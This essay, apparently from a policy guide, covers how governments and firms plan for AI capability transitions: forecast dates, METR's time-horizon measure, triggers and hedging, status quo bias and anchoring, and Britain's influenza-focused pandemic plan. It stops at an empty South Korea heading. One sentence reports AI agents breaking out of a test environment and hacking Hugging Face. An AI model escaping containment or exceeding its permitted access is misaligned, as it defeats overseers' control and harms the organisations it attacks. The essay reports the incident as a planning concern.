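# How governments and firms plan for AI capability transitions of uncertain date

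## What a capability transition is and what planning for one involves

AI systems gain new abilities every few months. Even frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general systems, often cannot predict which abilities will come next. Most of these gains matter little to someone who drafts laws, guards a computer network or sets a research budget, but a few would matter a great deal. Governments, developers and other organisations therefore prepare for large changes in AI without knowing when they will happen, and often without knowing much about what they will involve.

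A capability transition is a change in what AI systems can do that is large enough to make existing plans, rules or budgets unsuitable, regardless of how the systems score on tests. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines "transformative AI" as AI that brings civilisational change. For example, it could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord also chose his threshold for its effect on plans, since those that produce results after it are likely to suffer serious disruption.

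One example is AI that finds and exploits software flaws unaided. A firm that takes several weeks to install a security patch is relying on the fact that few people can turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack in that time. Thousands of copies of an AI that could do this in hours would make the firm's schedule reckless. AI systems have already found flaws that human experts had missed for decades, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide that the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents (systems that carry out long chains of actions towards a goal) broke out of their test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face.

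AI that does most AI research would disrupt a different set of plans. Plans that rely on a law that takes three years to pass, or a safety review that takes a month for each model, depend on new models arriving at about the pace human researchers can manage. If each model did much of the work on its successor, models would arrive at shorter and shorter intervals, leaving less time to check each one. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. The loop is not complete, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a progress report of November 2026, shows movement towards it. OpenAI estimates that in March its agents completed 23% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October 46%.

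For either change, planners have to account for three separate uncertainties: when it will come, what form it will take, and whether anyone will be able to tell that it has happened.

### When it comes

Forecasts of the date differ by decades, and they do not all concern the same event. Daniel Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project and was lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress. Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's probability distribution from earlier in 2026, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes his newer and much more alarmed view from November. The Metaculus figures come from the July 2026 question list on that website, which pools its users' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June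 2026) gives their answers beside those of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* restates OpenAI's target. In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term with no agreed definition.

| Source | What would have to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
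| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system that passes a set of language, exam and video-game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "general AI system" that passes a long adversarial Turing test and hard knowledge and coding tests, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
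| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI: AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median expert 2050, median superforecaster 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher able to make progress on deep learning and alignment | Target: March 2028 |

Different definitions explain part of the spread. The second Metaculus question requires some skill with physical objects, so it could stay open for years after AI had overtaken people at desk work. But Kokotajlo's earlier bar is at least as high as the Institute's, and his median still falls twenty years before its experts' median, so they also disagree about how soon AI will reach a given level of capability. The Institute's dates are also conditional on AGI existing before 2100. Its median expert gave that an 80% chance, and without the condition the median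 date would fall later than 2050. OpenAI's entry has no probability attached.

Most of these figures predate the November findings about Anthropic (described below) that helped push several forecasters towards earlier dates. Mother Jones reports that the consensus even among the people most worried about AI is that the extreme risks are a few years away, not months.

### METR's time horizon

Many of the shorter forecasts lean on a single measurement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers pay skilled people to do a set of software tasks, record how long each task takes them, and then run AI agents on the same tasks. For each AI model they fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time *t*:

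$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long an AI system can run by itself, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It is also not a clean boundary between success and failure. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

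The horizon has grown exponentially, but estimates of its doubling time differ. The original paper estimated about seven months since 2019. After enlarging its task set in January, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series, about the same as the original estimate, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. 80,000 Hours uses four months for the period since 2024. The choice of starting year therefore accounts for much of the difference. The choice of tasks also matters, since the old set gave 109 days for models since 2024. In March, METR corrected a fitting error that had inflated the horizons of recent models, so 89 days is probably a little short.

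These differences in doubling time matter to a planner. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to one of a working month, about 167 hours, requires 3.4 doublings. That takes ten months if each doubling takes 89 days, a little over thirteen months if each takes four months, and nearly two years if each takes seven.

METR has too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. It needs tasks that a model fails to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those 31; the other times were estimates. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 320 minutes, the confidence interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged set "nearly saturated", and in May METR added a warning that measurements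 above 16 hours are unreliable. Longer tasks are slow to produce because someone has to write them and other people have to spend days or weeks doing them.

METR published a new round of results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents them and adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The round includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful.

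The doubling time in METR's time horizon trend has held up fairly well. In a reanalysis of the human timings, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, although a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the time horizon also do not represent equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty climbs steadily beyond thirty minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

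METR's tasks may also not resemble real jobs, since they are self-contained and mostly have answers that a computer can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's own numbers support him. Its agents succeed at slightly under half of the tasks that take two to four hours, while METR's chart shows the best models succeeding at half of tasks that take more than 16 hours. The comparison is rough because the models and scoring methods differ, but a date read directly off METR's chart is probably too early for messy work.

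### What form it takes, and whether anyone can tell

Two planners who expect AI to do most AI research by the same date can still need different plans, because the change could take different forms. AI might remain a very good tool. In 80,000 Hours' account of this scenario, systems become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay poor at vague, long-running ones, and people remain the bottleneck. A programmer who codes ten times faster but spends only half the working day on code gets roughly twice as much done overall. Alternatively, AI might drive its own improvement in a feedback loop, producing three to five years of progress in less than one.

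AI agents are currently better at some parts of AI development than others. OpenAI's agents, working alone, succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Regulators have time to watch and adjust if AI remains a tool, but if AI systems start developing their own successors, effective oversight has to be in place beforehand.

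Ord compares AGI to a cloud that hikers pass through on their way up a mountain, to show how hard it may be to recognise when AGI has arrived. The mist thickens so gradually that the hikers can't say when they entered the cloud, though it later thins until they all agree that they are above it. The idea of a cloud is still useful to them, especially on the ground, when they are deciding whether to bring a rope. Ord says that, for AGI, it is already getting misty.

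Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has set itself a threshold, which Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. It then gave METR's researchers eleven weeks inside the company to examine the claim.

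METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though the true multiple could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. That range includes Anthropic's threshold of 2. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, which on the simplest arithmetic means AI alone accounts for a factor of 1.8, just below the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it, in a comment that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because, as the assessment discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was ambiguous even to those who saw it.

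### The parts of a plan

The troublesome assumptions in a plan are default assumptions, which nobody chose and which the plan takes for granted because they hold now. One example is that an attacker needs weeks to exploit a flaw. Ord warns of a related mistake, in which a minister hears that experts disagree about when a transition will come and adopts whichever credible date is convenient. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as before because the experts find it credible that it won't.

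Lead time is the time between deciding on a measure and having it in working order. Planners need to compare it with the warning time, which is the interval between a sign clear enough to act on and the transition itself. Ord gives the example of a book, which he says has a lead time of about five years. This covers planning, winning a contract, writing, publication, and a year or more before the book has much effect. He also estimates about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within those five years.

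If an unmistakable sign were to come one year ahead, an author who waited for it would finish four years too late. To finish in time, the author would have to start at least four years before the sign, relying only on a probability. Starting now gives the author roughly a four in five chance of finishing in time. Planners can narrow such a gap by doing the slow steps early, or by acting on an earlier, less reliable sign and accepting false alarms.

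That sign is a trigger if a plan names it in advance as the observable event or measurement on which people should act. Triggers suit measures that take less time to put in place than the warning allows. They also require a method of observation that still works when the trigger is reached. An agency that decided in January 2026 to act once METR's time horizon reached 40 hours would have found by May that METR could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

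If no trigger can come early enough, planners can only hedge, which means preparing for an outcome that may not be the most likely one. Kokotajlo's earlier distribution had a median of 2030 but gave a 27% chance of arrival by 2028. A government that accepted this forecast and prepared only for 2030 would have had about a one in four chance of being unready.

Finally, a plan needs review dates, fixed days on which someone checks the assumptions whether or not a trigger has fired. In August 2025, 80,000 Hours forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near the maximum on the hardest tier. A plan based on that forecast, with its first review in 2027, would by then have been relying on a timeline that was years too slow.

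## Status quo bias and anchoring in forecasts and plans

Status quo bias and anchoring could lead people to review a plan on schedule yet leave most of it unchanged. Status quo bias is a stronger preference for the present arrangement than its merits and the expense and effort of changing it justify. Anchoring is adjusting an estimate too little from a starting number, even an irrelevant one. A ministry prone to both might keep a fifteen-year schedule for AI long after its own advisers had halved their estimates. Experiments support both biases, though less uniformly than popular accounts suggest, and the evidence from AI forecasts is more mixed.

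### Preferring what is already in place

Samuelson and Zeckhauser ran the standard experiments on status quo bias, published in 1988 as *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. They gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA, a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. In one, some students read that they had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, Treasury bills and municipal bonds. Others read that they had inherited a portfolio, with much of it already in one of the four, and that switching would cost almost nothing in tax or commission. The investments and their returns were the same in every version.

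Municipal bonds attracted 32% of the students who inherited cash, 47% of those who inherited municipal bonds, and 21% of those who inherited something else. These groups were small (only 19 students inherited the bonds), and for the other three investments the differences could easily have been chance. The pattern is clearer across the whole questionnaire. Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the answers and fitted two lines:

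$$S = 0.17 + 0.83N \qquad\qquad A = 0.83N$$

Here *N* is the share of people who pick an option from a neutral list, *S* is the share who pick it when it is the status quo, and *A* is the share who pick it when another option is the status quo. If four options are equally attractive, the status quo gets about 38% of the choices and the others get about 21% each. Unpopular options gain the most in proportion. An option that 9% of people would pick from a neutral list gets about 25% when it is the status quo.

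Two other questions look more like official planning. In one, students acting as water commissioner divided scarce water between a town and its farmers after reading how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. When that figure was 100,000 acre-feet, they gave the town 153,000 on average. When it was 300,000, they gave it 200,000. A difference of 200,000 acre-feet in the earlier allocation therefore changed the average decision by 47,000, or about a quarter as much, although all the students had the same information about what the town and the farmers needed.

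In the other question, students leased aircraft for an airline, one year at a time, after reading a forecast of good or bad business conditions. They could change the fleet between years at no cost. In the cleanest version, 87% chose a large fleet when a good forecast came first, but 66% did when the good forecast followed a bad year. Earlier versions of the task showed weaker effects, and one showed a slight effect in the opposite direction.

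Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real choices among 9,185 Harvard employees, who were enrolled in eight health plans in 1986, several of them new since 1980. New staff had no plan to keep, so their choices show what people preferred when starting afresh. Among staff aged 42 to 51, 23% of new enrollees chose the old Blue Cross plan, compared with 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980. The gap was similar or wider in other age groups, and fewer than 4% of staff switched plans in an ordinary year. Some of the gap may reflect good reasons to stay, since Blue Cross let people choose their doctor and switching could mean losing that doctor. When a cheaper Blue Cross plan appeared, many existing members moved to it.

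The pension data are weaker evidence than the health plan data, though the two are often cited together. Members of the American teachers' pension scheme could change how their future contributions were split between bonds and shares every year for free, yet only 28% had ever done so. That suggests inertia, but new members divided their money in much the same way, so most old members would probably have chosen a similar split if they had started afresh.

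Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the imaginary decisions with 311 and then 316 American adults, using preregistered methods. They estimate that the original study had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. The bias still appeared in three of the four decisions. The odds of choosing an investment were 1.7 to 3.2 times as high when it was the status quo as when another option was, and the odds of choosing an academic job were 1.8 to 4.9 times as high. The effect was most consistent when people divided a road-safety budget.

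Status quo bias mostly did not appear when people chose the colour of a car they had ordered. Xiao and colleagues point out that changing the colour only requires telling the dealer and carries no risk, whereas a new job might mean moving house and might turn out badly. If they are right, part of what looks like bias in the other decisions is caution about difficulties and risks that the questions did not mention.

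### Starting from the wrong number

The water commissioners' answers are also an example of anchoring. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among people who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman's account does not give the number of participants.

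Much larger studies have also found anchoring, though mostly with more informative anchors than a number from a wheel. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, by Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, tested four anchoring questions on 6,344 participants in 36 samples. For one question, some participants learned that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, others that it is less than 6,000 miles away, and both groups then estimated the distance. Across the four questions, the average estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, and every sample showed the effect on every question. Even at 1.17, a random person from the high-anchor group would give a larger estimate than a random person from the low-anchor group about 80% of the time, if both sets of estimates follow a bell curve.

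These anchors were true statements, so someone with no idea of the distance had some reason to stay near them. The effect looks less secure when the anchor is a random number from a wheel, which gives people no reason to stay near it. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average gap between high and low anchors at 0.825 standard deviations and finds that it stays large after correction for unpublished failures. But a preprint of the same work, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reports reduced or null effects when the anchors are random numbers and when people have incentives or know the subject.

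That matters less for planners than it might seem, because they rarely start from random numbers. Last year's budget and the median date from a well-known survey are both relevant and deserve some weight. Such numbers do harm when they are out of date and planners adjust them too little.

The size of the anchoring effect also depends on the task. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of the prices people say they would pay or accept, found a moderate effect, smaller than early reports suggested. In a setting closer to government, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues pooled experiments on numerical decisions in law, such as damages and prison terms. According to Palo Alto University's summary, *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, they also found anchoring, and its strength varied with the situation.

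Tversky and Kahneman thought that anchoring also makes people too sure of their estimates. When researchers asked for a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the value fell outside it about 30% of the time. People seem to start from their best guess and adjust too little in either direction. Someone who thinks 2035 is the most likely date for a capability transition, and then adds a few years on each side, has probably made the range too narrow.

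The same tendency makes long plans look safer than they are. People preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to betting on one red marble from a bag that was half red (a 50% chance). A plan with seven independent steps, each 90% likely to finish on time, also has a 48% chance of finishing on time.

People also tend to underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people quantities that multiplied by a constant factor each year, such as an index of pollution, and asked them to extend the series by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

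AI planners face series like this. Suppose that METR's time horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months, so it was 2 hours a year ago. Someone who expects the past year's gain of 14 hours to repeat in each of the next two years would forecast 44 hours, but the doubling trend gives 1,024 hours.

### How AI forecasts have compared with outcomes

Experts' forecasts about AI depend heavily on how the survey question describes the present. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the equivalent date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should have been no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

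Anchoring might explain some of this gap. Before answering the question about all occupations, researchers had considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. They may have used their estimates for those jobs as a starting point. They may also have taken "occupation" to include things people want from a human, such as a nurse's company. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

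Forecasts whose dates have passed allow a better check. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

Another group did better over a shorter period. Between November 2024 and January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). The research group Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results.

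| Measure | Figure at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixes to real software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
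| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers and technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The second figures for FrontierMath and SWE-bench come from o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open. Its 24% on FrontierMath already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts. They were right to, since o3's score was real evidence, but the difference shows how closely forecasts can follow the latest published result.

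Revenue and Cybench are the most likely cases of anchoring, because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure for both. Its revenue figure of $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. The same multiple of the true total would have given about $22 billion, which closes only 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year. Epoch AI found that many respondents had assumed it would double or triple, so they expected exponential growth but chose too low a rate.

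On Cybench, respondents were told that the best score was 35%, because the organisers did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Respondents forecast a rise of 27 points, to 62%. If they had added the same rise to the correct figure, they would have forecast 72% and halved their error. Their written reasons also suggest other causes, such as some respondents' belief that developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

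Respondents also overestimated some changes. They expected public concern about technology to reach 2%, but it barely moved. They also overestimated scores on SWE-bench, although flaws in the test may partly explain the error. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the test's 500 problems and found that at least 59% of those audited had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole test, which would put the highest score achievable without cheating near 84%, below the median forecast of 88%.

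The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster early progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project later graded the scenario's 2025 predictions and found that measured progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. Metaculus users made a similar error. In the months after GPT-4's release in 2023, their median date for "weakly general" AI was around 2026. By July 2026 it had moved to August 2028, even though AI systems had become far more capable. The question's strict terms may explain part of the delay.

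These forecasts erred in both directions, so they do not support a rule that people always expect too little from AI. Specialists in 2022 badly underestimated progress in mathematics. Enthusiasts in 2025 were close on most benchmarks, far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. A planner who moved every forecast earlier would correct some of these errors and make others worse.

No published study appears to have tested status quo bias or anchoring in officials or managers planning for AI. The claim that these biases distort their plans is a plausible inference from experiments on other people and other decisions. Samuelson and Zeckhauser argue that real organisations face pressures absent from a questionnaire, such as habit, company policy and the reputation of whoever made the earlier choice. They mention the US Bureau of Reclamation, which had never halted a dam once construction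 began, even when it found safety flaws.

But organisations can hire analysts and spend months on a decision, while the students had about 20 minutes for the whole questionnaire. Money already spent also has a weak effect on choices in the laboratory. Klein and colleagues asked people whether they would go to a football match in freezing weather, and having paid for the ticket raised their willingness by only 0.27 standard deviations.

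### When keeping the present arrangement is reasonable

A default assumption in an official projection can be hard to notice because it looks like no assumption at all. The US Congressional Budget Office projects federal finances thirty years ahead, which requires assuming a rate of productivity growth. An extra half a percentage point a year would leave the economy about 16% larger after thirty years. A budget office may have good reasons to stay close to the historical rate, since evidence on AI's effect is thin and a volatile projection is hard to use. But it is still assuming that AI will do no more for growth than earlier technologies did.

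Chatham House, a London policy institute, advises governments to label such assumptions as assumptions and to work out what would follow if they failed. For example, it says the backers of a policy that succeeds only if AI performance keeps growing steadily should ask what harm the policy would do if performance flattened.

Keeping the status quo is often the right choice, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser list several reasons for it that involve no bias. Switching may take more money or effort than the better arrangement is worth. Alternatives may be uncertain, or take time and money to find. Analyzing the options also takes effort, so someone who chose carefully once can reasonably keep that choice until circumstances change. This last reason is weak for AI, because circumstances change every few months.

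Waiting also has value when a decision is hard to undo and better information is coming. Suppose a ministry can spend £10 million now on a defence against AI-run cyberattacks, or wait a year, when it will know whether it needs one. If it puts the chance of needing the defence at 30%, waiting reduces its expected spending from £10 million to £3 million. But an attack could come before the defence is ready and cost £100 million. Waiting is cheaper if the delay adds less than 7 percentage points to the chance of such an attack. A ministry that decides to wait after making this comparison is not showing status quo bias, though it may be if it never considered how likely an early attack was.

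Samuelson and Zeckhauser could detect bias at Harvard by comparing existing staff with new staff, who had no current plan to keep. A government usually has no such comparison group. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord offered a substitute that needs only a thought experiment. They designed it for the debate about human enhancement, where many people opposed raising human intelligence but would have been just as opposed to lowering it.

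The test applies to any quantity that can be raised or lowered, such as the length of an AI safety review. Suppose a regulator takes a month to examine each new model, and someone proposes two months. Officials object that this would delay useful products. Bostrom and Ord would then ask about shortening the review to two weeks. If officials say this would also be worse, because examiners would miss dangerous abilities, they are claiming that a month is at or near the best length, and they need to give a reason for believing it.

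There may be a good reason to keep the examination period at one month. Trials may have shown that examiners find almost nothing new after the fourth week, or developers and examiners may have built their schedules around a month, which would make any change expensive. But if the regulator chose a month only because it suited a time when models were simpler and arrived less often, there is no reason to think it is still best, and Bostrom and Ord would suspect status quo bias. Their reversal test does not show that two months would be better than one, because two weeks might be better still.

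Bostrom and Ord added a second version, the double reversal test, for cases where people defend the present arrangement by pointing to the risk or cost of change. Suppose new models become harder to examine, so that a month's review finds fewer of their dangerous abilities, and the regulator hires more examiners to restore the old standard. Later, better tools make models as easy to examine as before, and the larger team can now do a more thorough review than the original one. If the regulator would keep the extra examiners because the better reviews are worth their salaries, it has reason to want better reviews today. If it would keep them only because dismissals are expensive, the example shows a cost of change but no bias.

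The main philosophical objection is that some preference for what exists may be rational. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Jacob Nebel, 2015) argues this by drawing on G. A. Cohen's view that people have a reason to keep a valuable thing simply because it exists, even when they could replace it with something slightly better. Someone can value an old friendship this way without thinking it the best possible one. The argument has little force for the length of a safety review, which nobody values for its own sake, but more for a profession or a form of self-government that an AI transition might replace. People may reasonably refuse to change those in either direction.

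The test is also less useful when a proposal would change several things at once, because it then has no single opposite to consider. A longer review, for example, might need a different legal basis, new staff and access to secret model files, and an official could accept some of these changes while rejecting others.

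## Britain's influenza plan and the Covid-19 pandemic

Pandemic planners also have to prepare for an event whose date nobody can predict. In 2011, British officials published a national strategy for a severe pandemic that might come in any year. They were much more confident about the cause, which they expected to be influenza, but in 2020 a coronavirus came instead. A plan for the most likely form of an event can fail if the event takes another form, because the measures needed may be missing or far too small, and there may be no time left to put them in place.

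Much of the evidence about the plan comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which could compel the government to hand over documents. Its chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in her first report, the *Module 1 report* (2024), that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". That is largely fair, but expecting influenza was more defensible than the other mistake, which was to assume that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading.

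### What the 2011 strategy assumed

Officials based the Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011) on a "reasonable worst case", a severe but plausible scenario that they derived from twentieth-century influenza. Up to half of the population would have symptoms, and up to 2.5% of those people would die. For the 2020 population of about 67 million, that gives

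$$67{,}000{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.025 = 837{,}500 \text{ deaths}$$

In the 2014 National Risk Assessment, the government's ranking of dangers to the country, officials advised national planners to prepare for about 750,000 deaths, although they called such a toll "relatively unlikely". They told local planners to prepare for up to 300,000 extra deaths over 15 weeks, according to the extract released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

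Officials also left the effect of countermeasures out of the worst-case scenario, because that effect would depend on the virus. As Hallett points out, calling Britain well prepared therefore meant that it could manage the deaths in that scenario, not that it could prevent them.

Officials started sensibly with a scenario without countermeasures, which shows how much harm there is to prevent, but they didn't go on to ask how much of it they could prevent. They thought they almost certainly couldn't contain a new virus abroad or when it arrived in Britain, and they expected local efforts to slow its spread to have little national effect. Their plan relied on medicines, hygiene and advice, such as to stay at home when ill. They wanted healthy people to carry on as normal for as long as possible.

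Britain did not plan for suppression, which means cutting infections so sharply that the epidemic shrinks. It had not prepared for mass testing, mass contact tracing, large-scale quarantine or a lockdown, and the Treasury had no plan for an economy in which most people had to stay at home.

The strategy does say that the plans "could be adapted" to another disease, such as severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Official risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 also mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for this plan, but the government did not produce it, and she is not satisfied that it ever existed.

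### How the assumption survived review

The National Risk Assessment and its 2019 successor contained only two scenarios for infectious disease in people, with very different worst-case death tolls.

| Edition | Pandemic influenza | Any other emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Planners expected an influenza outbreak to be huge and prepared to cope with it. They expected outbreaks of other diseases to be small enough to control with basic contact tracing, and they built capacity to match. England's specialist centres for dangerous airborne diseases routinely had eight beds between them, and Public Health England, the health protection agency, regarded a few hundred cases as large-scale. Covid-19 spread as widely as pandemic influenza but called for the tracing and isolation that planners had provided only for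 small outbreaks.

In 2013 the department's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, said that a new infectious disease was likely to emerge, but that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact more precisely. Officials then based their own estimate on figures from SARS, which gave a worst case of 200 deaths.

Officials did review their work, revising the National Risk Assessment every year from 2006 to 2014 and again in 2016. The Department of Health (2011) page of evidence for the strategy, last updated in June 2014, lists new reviews of antiviral drugs, mass gatherings, face masks and school closures, all about influenza. In 2017 the government reaffirmed its policy of relying on voluntary compliance. In November 2018, and again a year later, officials noted that the strategy needed a "refresh", meaning a minor update. Sally Davies, England's chief medical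 officer from 2010 to 2019, could not recall any debate about adding other kinds of pandemic.

A few people questioned the method. In her 2010 review of Britain's response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, Deirdre Hine recorded unease that planners might mistake a worst-case scenario for a prediction. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that departments used the risk assessment unevenly when deciding how to prevent emergencies. He raised the point twice more in 2014.

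Katharine Hammond, who from 2016 ran the office that produced the assessments, told the Inquiry that the office lacked the capacity to plan for many pandemic scenarios. That constraint was real, but one more scenario, for a different disease that spread as widely as influenza, would have exposed the gap.

### Exercise Cygnus and the unfinished work

In October 2016 more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency forums and prisons spent three days rehearsing their response to a severe influenza pandemic. The rehearsal, Exercise Cygnus, was set in the seventh week of an outbreak that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths, so participants could not practise stopping the virus early.

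Even so, the exercise showed that Britain was unready for influenza, the disease it expected. The exercise report called the country's preparations "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic" and set out 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals, social care and the services that handle deaths could not expand enough. Participants also tended to rely on their memories of swine flu, which had been mild, rather than on the plans.

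In February 2017 a ministerial committee came close to questioning the assumption when it agreed that the government should consider keeping non-essential workers at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. Officials then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the work but left all three items out of its work plan, and the committee never met again.

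The board was supposed to finish by early 2018, but that April ministers gave it another year. By then the government was also preparing to leave the European Union, and it moved staff from pandemic work to Operation Yellowhammer, its planning for a no-deal exit. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. In June 2020, several months into the pandemic, the government had still not finished acting on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus.

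Brexit explains only part of this. The programme was late before Yellowhammer took its staff, and Hallett concludes that it would have missed its deadline anyway. Finishing it would probably not have produced mass testing or quarantine, since these were not in the work plan. Yellowhammer also had some benefits. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, said it had made Britain "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 people it could move to the pandemic response. Stocks of critical medicines were also larger.

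### South Korea after its MERS outbreak

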